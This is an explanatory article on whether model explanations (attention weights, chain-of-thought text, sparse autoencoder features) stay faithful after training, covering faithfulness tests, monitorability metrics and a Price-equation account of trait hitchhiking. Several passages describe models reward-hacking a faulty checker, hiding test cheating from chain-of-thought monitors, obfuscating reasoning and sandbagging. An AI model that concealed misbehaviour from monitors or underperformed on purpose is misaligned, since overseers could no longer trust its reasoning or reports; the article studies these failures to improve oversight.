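# When Explanations of AI Models Are Reliable by Default, and When Further Training Breaks Them

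## What is an explanation of a model, and why might its reliability depend on training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and no programmer writes down the rules it follows. The people who build a model therefore may not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to find out by using explanations. An explanation is anything a person can get from a model, whether numbers, text or internal features, and use to say why the model produced an output.

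Some explanations are by-products. Developers train a model to translate well or solve arithmetic problems, and they also get something that seems to show how the model does the task. Further training to make the model more helpful, better at mathematics or cheaper to run may also change this explanation. Whether anyone should still trust it afterwards is an open question, and the answer may differ between kinds of explanation.

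### Attention weights, chains of thought and sparse features

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside a Transformer every token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every position *j* it may draw on, scales the results by the square root of the key's length *d*, and turns them into shares with the softmax function:

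$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The numbers *a* are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. They measure how much the model draws on each position when it processes a token. In a model that generates text, those positions are the token's own and the earlier ones. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

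Vaswani and colleagues showed some of these weights in their paper. For the word "its", two attention heads (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) put nearly all their weight on a few positions, apparently to link the pronoun to what it stood for. Vaswani and colleagues called interpretability a possible "side benefit" of the design. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) later treated each weight as a direct indication of how important an input is. That reading is natural, but it claims more than the formula supports, because a weight is only one position's share in one head's average. The 2017 model's encoder, which processes the input sentence, had 48 heads in six layers, and later layers may use or ignore that average. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions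 at all.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps and showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to elicit it in large models. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with a man who has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. The chain of thought starts with five balls, adds six, and gets eleven. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write such text at length. The model uses each token as input when generating later ones, so a chain of thought can be part of the computation as well as a description of it, but it is not guaranteed to be either.

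Sparse features take more effort to obtain. The vectors inside a running network, its activations, are hard to read one number at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In their version the encoder computes how active each feature *i* is on the activation vector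 *x*, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from the active features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features stay silent on most tokens. The vector *W*<sup>dec</sup> for a feature is its direction. Training the autoencoder means minimising this loss, averaged over many activations:

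$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. The second term multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction. Without this multiplication, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking a feature's activity and lengthening its direction to match.

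Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of the bridge, though they had fitted the autoencoder on text alone. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the explanation may leave out up to 35% of it. They wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

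### Faithful, plausible, legible, monitorable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If a developer adds a component to a classifier and trains it on human-written explanations to justify each decision, its explanations will read well, but nothing ensures that they give the real reasons for the decision. In a courtroom, this could be worse than having no explanation, because a persuasive but false one would give a judge false grounds for trusting a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

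An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but none of the highlights would show the model's actual reasons. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified, and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation might be faithful enough for one model or task but not for another. This raises the question of what makes faithfulness vary between models.

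Legibility is how easily a person or another model can read and follow an explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 to 4, and separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the same output. A chain of thought can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused and has little to do with the answer, and it can get full marks for coverage while being in a language the user cannot read.

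Reasoning that is easy to read can also mislead readers about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's solution to a geometry problem and had the model continue many times from each point in its reasoning, to see how often it reached the same final answer. At one step the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching that answer did not change. At a later step, phrased almost identically, it wondered about the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%, but a reader has no obvious way to tell from the wording which step mattered.

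Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, as Emmons and colleagues point out, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation perfectly as a process of reasoning. Much recent work therefore studies monitorability, how well a reader can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its explanation. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *Y* a property of the output, say whether a program cheats on its tests. The gain from monitoring, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of *Y* that reads *X* and *Z*, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only *X*. They prove that

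$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where *I*, the conditional mutual information, measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about *Y* once the prompt is known. A real monitor will usually fall short of the best possible one. It may misread the reasoning, or understand the reasoning and misjudge the property.

A chain of thought can be monitorable or faithful without being both. If it merely rationalises an answer the model had already settled on, it is unfaithful, but it can still carry information about that answer that a monitor may use. Reasoning in a private code could be entirely faithful, yet an outside monitor would learn nothing from it. Safety researchers worry most about obfuscation, a change after which the reasoning text no longer shows behaviour that still occurs. Two of the model's abilities affect how easily this could happen. Its no-CoT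 capability is how hard a task it can do without writing any reasoning, and its CoT controllability is how well it can shape its reasoning text on instruction while still doing the task.

### How training puts pressure on an explanation

Models go through several rounds of training before anyone uses them, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the later rounds as increasingly elaborate pipelines. The usual components are these:

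- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues on a smaller, curated set of example answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of outputs to train a reward model, then makes outputs that score well more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a function that checks the output automatically, as one can for a sum.
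- Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or internal values of a teacher model.

Reinforcement learning creates selection pressure, meaning that some outputs or internal states become more common because they go with higher reward. Discussions of whether a developer has "trained on" an explanation often leave unclear what kind of pressure, if any, the explanation was under.

Training puts no pressure on an explanation when the reward neither depends on the explanation nor varies with it. This is the case when a researcher fits an autoencoder to a finished model and uses it only to examine the model.

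Incidental optimization occurs when training aimed at something else also changes an explanation. RLHF that scores only final answers is a likely case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that largely the same parameters may produce both the answer and the reasoning before it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the term "trait hitchhiking" for the general phenomenon, in which training that makes highly rewarded outputs more common can also make other properties of those outputs more common, though no one asked for them.

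Direct pressure is a reward or penalty computed from the explanation itself. For example, a developer might have a second model read the chain of thought and deduct points for signs of cheating. A penalty on the length of the reasoning also counts because it is computed from the text, even though its purpose is to save money and its effect on the content is incidental.

People often mistake the absence of direct pressure for the absence of any pressure. A developer who promises never to reward or penalise the chain of thought has ruled out only direct pressure. Anwar and colleagues report obfuscation "even in the absence of any optimization pressure" against the chain of thought, but the training still rewarded the task, so incidental optimization remains a possible cause.

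### The claim under test

The claim is that two models with the same architecture can differ in how far their explanations can be trusted, because their developers trained them differently. If so, the faithfulness of an explanation would depend on how the model was trained, and claims such as "attention is interpretable" or "reasoning models show their work" would be incomplete unless they specified the training.

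Even before any experiment, there is good reason to think that an explanation's reliability depends on training. The architecture guarantees that attention weights sum to one, but not that a large weight marks a cause, because training decides what the queries, keys and values contain. For reasoning text, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this claim when it calls the chain of thought "a learned representation whose contents depend on the pressures that shape it". Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a well-rewarded output, and a monitor then uses it for a different purpose. This works if training happened to preserve the information the monitor needs in a form it can use, which a task reward alone does not ensure.

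Architecture could still matter a lot. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so however it is trained, it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. Model size and skill could matter too. Training that improves a model at a task may also reduce its need for written reasoning on that task, which could make its chain of thought less faithful even if training never rewarded concealment. The cleanest evidence would come from models that share an architecture and a starting point, differ only in later training, and take the same faithfulness test. Even then, researchers would need to measure changes in ability separately.

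The safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised an older version of the worry in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which called for "robust-to-training transparency", meaning tools that stay correct even when developers train directly on their output. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a training penalty for that reading. If the tool is robust, the penalty cannot produce a model that still cares about gold coins while the tool shows that it does not. Hubinger distinguished this from inspecting a finished model, rewarding a model for being transparent, and building transparency into the architecture, and judged progress on it "essentially nonexistent" at the time. One experiment he suggested was to train a small model until all its attention heads did well on a score associated with heads that copy text, then check whether they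 had really been reduced to copying or scored well some other way.

Hubinger's strict standard concerns training that puts direct pressure on an explanation. Much of the training that language models undergo doesn't use explanations, so an explanation could fail this standard and still remain usable after ordinary training. It could also degrade unnoticed during that training, since a developer who isn't training on an explanation has less reason to check it.

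## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

To tell whether training has made a model's explanations less faithful, researchers have to measure faithfulness before and after the training. They can't compare an explanation directly with the model's real reasons, so they measure something related, such as whether the answer changes when the explanation changes. These measures often disagree, and most can also change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

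### Changing the explanation and watching the answer

If a model uses its written reasoning to reach an answer, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built four tests on this idea and illustrated them with 5!, the product 1×2×3×4×5:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for the final answer.
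- Adding mistakes changes a step, so that the product comes to 100 instead of 120, and lets the model carry on from there.
- Filler tokens replace the whole text with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the text but keeps its meaning.

In every test except paraphrasing, an unchanged answer is evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. If paraphrasing the reasoning changes the answer, that is evidence of unfaithfulness, because it suggests that the exact wording carried information a reader would not notice.

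These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. A model that has memorized 5! will answer 120 whatever the text contains, so it fails the test even if the written steps are a fair account of how it could work the answer out. The opposite error matters more for safety. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads a model to write a slanted argument, and the argument then leads to the hinted answer. Damaging the argument changes the answer, so the reasoning passes, but a reader never learns about the hint. A truncated explanation may also be unlike anything the model has seen before, and the answer may change for that reason alone (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*).

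### Planting a hint

Another approach is to add a hint that may change the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose the first time. The researcher counts only the cases where the model switches to B. The hint presumably caused the switch, so reasoning that never mentions it has left out a cause. The test can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else.

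Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from being unfaithful, because any short text must omit most of what happens inside a network. On three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Many of the same chains of thought, more than half for some models, passed other tests, including filler tokens. Sampling more answers also produced more mentions of the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 0.9. With hints hidden in metadata, extra samples made little difference.

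The sampling result is less reassuring than it looks, because 16 samples would be enough to reach 0.9 if each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, whatever the question. Someone monitoring a model reads only the chain of thought it wrote on that occasion, which would leave the professor out 87% of the time.

Researchers must also decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. Text patterns alone classified 74.4% as faithful. Text patterns combined with a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints that appeal to the wish to please someone, where the combined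 method gave 97.3% and the Sonnet judge gave 53.9%. The choice of classifier also changed how models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the combined method and seventh by the Sonnet judge. A drop from 80% in one paper to 60% in another may therefore reflect only a difference in classifiers, and a comparison before and after training needs to use the same one.

Tests that use misleading hints also stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores the hints leaves nothing to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls this a "vanishing signal problem" and instead checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

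### Grading the text

Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade reasoning for legibility and coverage, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The grader receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and follows a written rubric. Grading requires no hints or tampering. They grade only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, where the model being graded probably needed to reason in writing. To check the scores, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text lowered its legibility score, and deleting steps lowered its coverage score. The five reasoning models they graded all averaged above 95% of full marks on both scales.

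Coverage measures whether the text contains steps that lead to the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. In one of the rubric's own examples, a model uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that a triangle's hypotenuse is 5, rejects this in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" that gives 2.92, and then answers 5. The reasoning gets full marks on both scales because it includes the steps a reader needs. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning also gets full coverage if the model claims to have guessed at random, a loophole that Emmons and colleagues acknowledge.

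A model can therefore get high grades while concealing what it is doing. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. When they added a reward for looking innocent to a monitor, average coverage at the end of training was 3.27, compared with 2.13 with the task reward alone. Legibility stayed near 4. The monitor's accuracy fell further under the added reward because the model wrote fuller solutions that looked more genuine, then gave an answer that exploited the fault.

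### Predicting behaviour: recall, false alarms and g-mean²

Monitorability tests score a reader, usually another language model, on how well it predicts some property of the behaviour. Its recall, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of runs with the property that it flags. Its true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it leaves alone, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − TNR. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, multiply the two:

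$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

G-mean² multiplies a monitor's recall (the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags) by its true-negative rate (the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged). A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. G-mean² was chosen over F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor has a recall and a true-negative rate of 0.99. If half of 10,000 runs involve cheating, its F1 is 0.99. If only 100 runs do, it catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 99 others, and its F1 falls to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. This stability is valuable because training often changes how common a behaviour is.

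The score still depends on both the model and the monitor, so replacing the monitor can change the score even if the model stays the same.

Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test, including outcome-property tests and process tests. In outcome-property tests, the output reveals the behaviour. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the task's tests, the model must have cheated. This label is reliable only if the task really is impossible. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with a few known solution routes, so a correct answer implies that the model took one of them. A wrong answer is not a clear negative, because the model may have taken a valid route and made an arithmetic mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true-negative rate to 1 and checked separately that the monitor did not flag everything.

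Intervention tests are the hint method with repeated sampling, and here recall needs more care. Suppose a model picks option B in 25% of runs without a hint and in 85% with one. Some of the hinted runs would have ended in B anyway, and nobody can tell which. If *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the two rates, the share of hinted B answers that the hint must have caused is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

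The metric gives a monitor full recall if it flags at least this share, and proportionally less below it:

$$\text{TPR}_{mc} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{TPR}_{obs}}{R}\right), \qquad \text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{mc}\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{1}\,\text{TNR}_{0}}$$

TPR<sub>obs</sub> is the share of hinted B answers that the monitor flags. TNR<sub>1</sub> is the share it does not flag among hinted runs that did not end in B, and TNR<sub>0</sub> is the same share among all runs without the hint.

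This is generous to the monitor. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that TPR<sub>mc</sub> is only an upper bound on causal recall, the share of answers really caused by the hint that the monitor flags. The lower bound is

$$\max\left(0, \frac{\text{TPR}_{obs} + R - 1}{R}\right)$$

In the example, a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted B answers gets a perfect TPR<sub>mc</sub>, but its causal recall could be as low as 58%, because the flagged answers may include every one that would have been B without the hint. The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, which is a reason to prefer open-ended questions. Training can also move the bounds in opposite directions. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to be easier to monitor, its score on logic problems with planted answers rose by 12.45 points using the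 upper bound and fell by 6.22 points using the lower bound.

Combining several rates into one number also hides which rate changed, so comparing two g-mean² figures requires the separate rates. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit nudges with implicit ones. In one setting, the monitors' detection rate was 11 percentage points higher for explicit nudges, but g-mean² barely differed (0.486 against 0.496) because false alarms were also more frequent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, the true-negative rate was near 1 for every model, so differences in the score came almost entirely from recall.

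OpenAI released part of the test suite in April 2026, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a flaw in the intervention tests. These tests run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. A useless hint will appear to have some positive effect about half the time by chance, and the original method kept every question that showed one. The new method uses a random 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, meaning an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and computes the score from the other 40%. This way, the chance results that led to a question being selected can't also inflate its score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the same split. It also sets the true-negative rate to 1 when there are no negatives, so if a model follows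 a hint in every run, the monitor gets a perfect score for avoiding false alarms without being tested on it.

Guan and colleagues used their metric to argue that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two large OpenAI training runs. However, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the newer GPT-6 Astra scores lower than earlier models.

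### Conditional mutual information

It is possible to measure how closely reasoning and output are linked without a monitor or any labels. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output, and let π be the probabilities the model assigns. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o\mid z,x)}{\pi(o\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the reasoning does not change the probability of any output. If a model writes one of two programs with equal probability, and the reasoning always determines which one, the value is log 2, or one bit.

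Anwar and colleagues, who also use a version of this quantity as a training reward, estimate it by sampling 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. They divide the probability of an output given its own chain of thought by its average probability across all 16. Because that average includes the output's own chain of thought, the ratio cannot exceed 16, and the estimate cannot exceed four bits.

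Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary, but not sufficient, for the reasoning to help a monitor. This mutual information is the sum of two parts. The monitor needs the first part, $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, which is what the reasoning *Z* reveals about the monitored property *Y*, given the prompt *X*. The second part is whatever else the reasoning reveals about the output once the property is known. For example, reasoning might determine which sorting algorithm a program uses but reveal nothing about whether the program cheats on its tests. Information written in a private code would also count in full, even if the monitor couldn't read it. When the researchers rewarded models for getting past a monitor, the estimated mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together on programming and mathematics tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93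 and 0.87. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the correlation was −0.1.

Mutual information is also hard to compare across training because it cannot exceed the uncertainty in the output. If training makes a model give the same answer to a prompt every time, the measure falls to zero even if the reasoning is faithful.

### Testing sparse features

Sparse autoencoders come with two standard measures. One is reconstruction error, which researchers often report as a share of variance. This treats all differences of the same size alike, though a small one may matter a great deal to the output. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction in place of the real activations, let the rest of the network run on it, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. With *L* for the model's average prediction loss, a common summary is

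$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 8.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, the autoencoder recovers 90%. That sounds better than it is. Zeros do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good beside them, and a rise of 0.5 can separate a strong language model from a much weaker one.

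An average over ordinary text also gives little information about rare behaviour, which may be what an auditor cares about most. Neither measure tests whether the features are labelled correctly, since shuffling all the labels would leave both numbers unchanged. Checking a label requires an experiment on the feature itself, as when Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature.

### Testing the tests

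Many measures of faithfulness are in use, but it is hard to check which of them give higher scores to more faithful explanations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard when the model's true reasoning is unknown, and that human judges can't supply one because they can't see inside the model either. Researchers have tried to get around this by constructing cases where they know the reason for the model's output.

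Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva tested faithfulness metrics in a 2026 meta-evaluation whose title states their conclusion, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Some problems in their benchmark, BonaFide, have essentially one way to reach the answer. One asks how many steps the Collatz procedure (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one) takes to get from 22 to 1. Unless the model remembered the answer, it has to compute 11, 34, 17 and so on, so a faithful explanation must include those numbers. Other cases alter the prompt in a way that changes the model's answer, so the alteration is a known cause of that answer.

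In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edited the facts that models rely on, so that the reason for an answer would be known. They made one copy of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so the right explanation for one copy is wrong for the other. A good metric should score the right explanation above the wrong one, which would happen half the time by guessing.

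One benchmark tested seven metrics, including the four from Lanham and colleagues, on two models and four tasks. None did significantly better than guessing in all eight comparisons. Paraphrasing came closest, with five. On the fact-checking task, the filler-tokens metric identified the right explanation 82% of the time for a Qwen model and 28% for a Gemma model. The benchmark's edits seem to have worked poorly on one task, but they almost always worked on fact-checking. Some of the lowest scores occur because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same mark, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. With a yes-or-no version of filler tokens, the Qwen figure drops from 82% to under 1%.

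A faithfulness metric can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several new metrics on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful because it acknowledged influences on its answers more openly. The models' scores differed significantly on every metric, but one metric ranked the less faithful model first. A statistically significant change in a metric after training is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness until someone has shown that higher scores on that metric mean greater faithfulness for that kind of model and task.

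### Did the behaviour stop, or only the mention?

Even a perfect detector of admissions would leave one problem, and it is the most important one for judging the effects of training. Suppose developers give a model 1,000 coding tasks before and after some further training, and count how often its reasoning mentions cheating on the tests. The count falls from 360 to 90. These invented figures show two ways that could happen:

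| | Before training | After, if cheating fell | After, if only mentions fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Cheating mentioned | 360 | 90 | 90 |
| Cheating not mentioned | 40 | 10 | 310 |
| Share of cheating mentioned | 90% | 90% | 22.5% |

In one case, the training made the model more honest and left its reasoning as informative as before. In the other, the model cheats as much as it did before training and hides most of the cheating. A developer who sees only the reasoning can't tell the two cases apart, because there are 90 mentions in both.

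The top row has to come from somewhere other than the reasoning. In their programming tasks, Anwar and colleagues show the model two tests and hide a third, so code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden one reveals cheating. A judge that relied on the chain of thought would have missed most of the 310 silent cheats, making the bad outcome look like the good one.

Even when the true rate is known, the share of cheats mentioned in the reasoning can mislead, because training can change the kind of cheating as well as the amount. Say that 300 of the original 400 cheats were elaborate and 285 of those were mentioned, while the other 100 were simple and 75 of those were mentioned. If training removes all the elaborate cheats and leaves the simple ones unchanged, the share mentioned falls from 90% to 75%, even though neither kind has become less likely to be mentioned. Comparing results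 on the same kinds of task before and after training would reveal this.

When the behaviour nearly disappears, the share becomes mostly noise. This happened in OpenAI's test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to hide what it can do. During a large reinforcement learning run, g-mean² on this test appeared to drop. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging and that many of the wrong answers still being scored were ordinary errors. Under their new filter, too few valid questions remain from about step 600 to report a score.

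A well-behaved model therefore provides little direct evidence about whether its reasoning would reveal misbehaviour. Partly for this reason, Guan and colleagues also test harmless properties, hoping that a model whose ordinary decisions are easy to read will be just as readable when it misbehaves. In the models they studied, results on these tests correlated with results on tests of misbehaviour, which gives the idea some support.

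## How can training change a property that nobody rewards?

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes as an analogy for trait hitchhiking, in which reinforcement learning also changes properties that the reward does not target. They borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to calculate how much a property changes. Developers rarely reward faithful reasoning, so the equation can also help predict when reasoning should stay faithful during training.

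### The Price equation for one training step

Think of a model's possible outputs as a population. Let Pr<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *a*) be the probability of prompt *x* together with output *a* at training step *t*. A trait is any property that can be scored, and *s*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *a*) is the score. It might be 1 if the output shows its working and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be a matter of degree. The trait's average level is

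$$T_t = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s_t(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$$

A training step makes some outputs more probable and others less so. The weighting ω records by how much:

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

An output with a weighting of 1.2 has become 20% more probable. The average of ω under the old probabilities is exactly 1, because the new probabilities also sum to one. (This assumes that the step does not produce any output that was impossible before.) The change in the trait is then

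$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T_t &= \mathbb{E}_{t+1}[s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line expresses the new average as a reweighted version of the old one. The third splits each new score into the old score plus its change, Δ*s*. The last line uses the definition of covariance, E[ω*s*] − E[ω]E[*s*], and E[ω] = 1. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

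The selection term is positive if the outputs that became more probable had more of the trait than average, and negative if they had less. It uses the scores from before the update, so it captures only changes in how often the model produces each output. The transmission term captures changes in the scores of outputs whose wording stays the same.

The transmission term is zero for many traits. Flattery is one, because whether a reply flatters the user does not depend on which version of the model wrote it. But if the trait is how active an internal feature is while the model processes a text, an update can change the trait's value for the same text, because the updated model processes that text differently.

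*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes the Price equation as a rearranged definition of the change in an average. No experiment could refute it, and it assumes nothing about what caused the change. ω, which is different from the reward, measures how each output's probability changed for any reason, including side effects of adjusting parameters that many outputs share.

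Reward does usually drive ω in reinforcement learning. Soubki and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive *A* and lowers that of the others. A trait more common among well-rewarded answers will therefore tend to have a positive selection term.

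### From 80% to 28% in ten updates

Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs show their reasoning and the other 20% are terse. One update multiplies the probability of every output that shows reasoning by 0.95, and of every terse output by 1.2. The new shares are 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% and 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%. The Price equation gives the same answer:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.76 - 1 \times 0.80 = -0.04$$

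Frank shows that this covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of ω on the trait. A yes-or-no trait with share *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 here. The slope is 0.95 − 1.2 = −0.25, so the covariance is 0.16 × (−0.25) = −0.04, as before.

The same two multipliers can't apply at the next update, because the shares would add up to 1.01, but the ratio between them can stay constant. The odds of showing reasoning start at 4 to 1. If each update multiplies them by 0.95/1.2, or about 0.79, they fall to about 0.39 to 1 after ten updates, which is a share of 28%.

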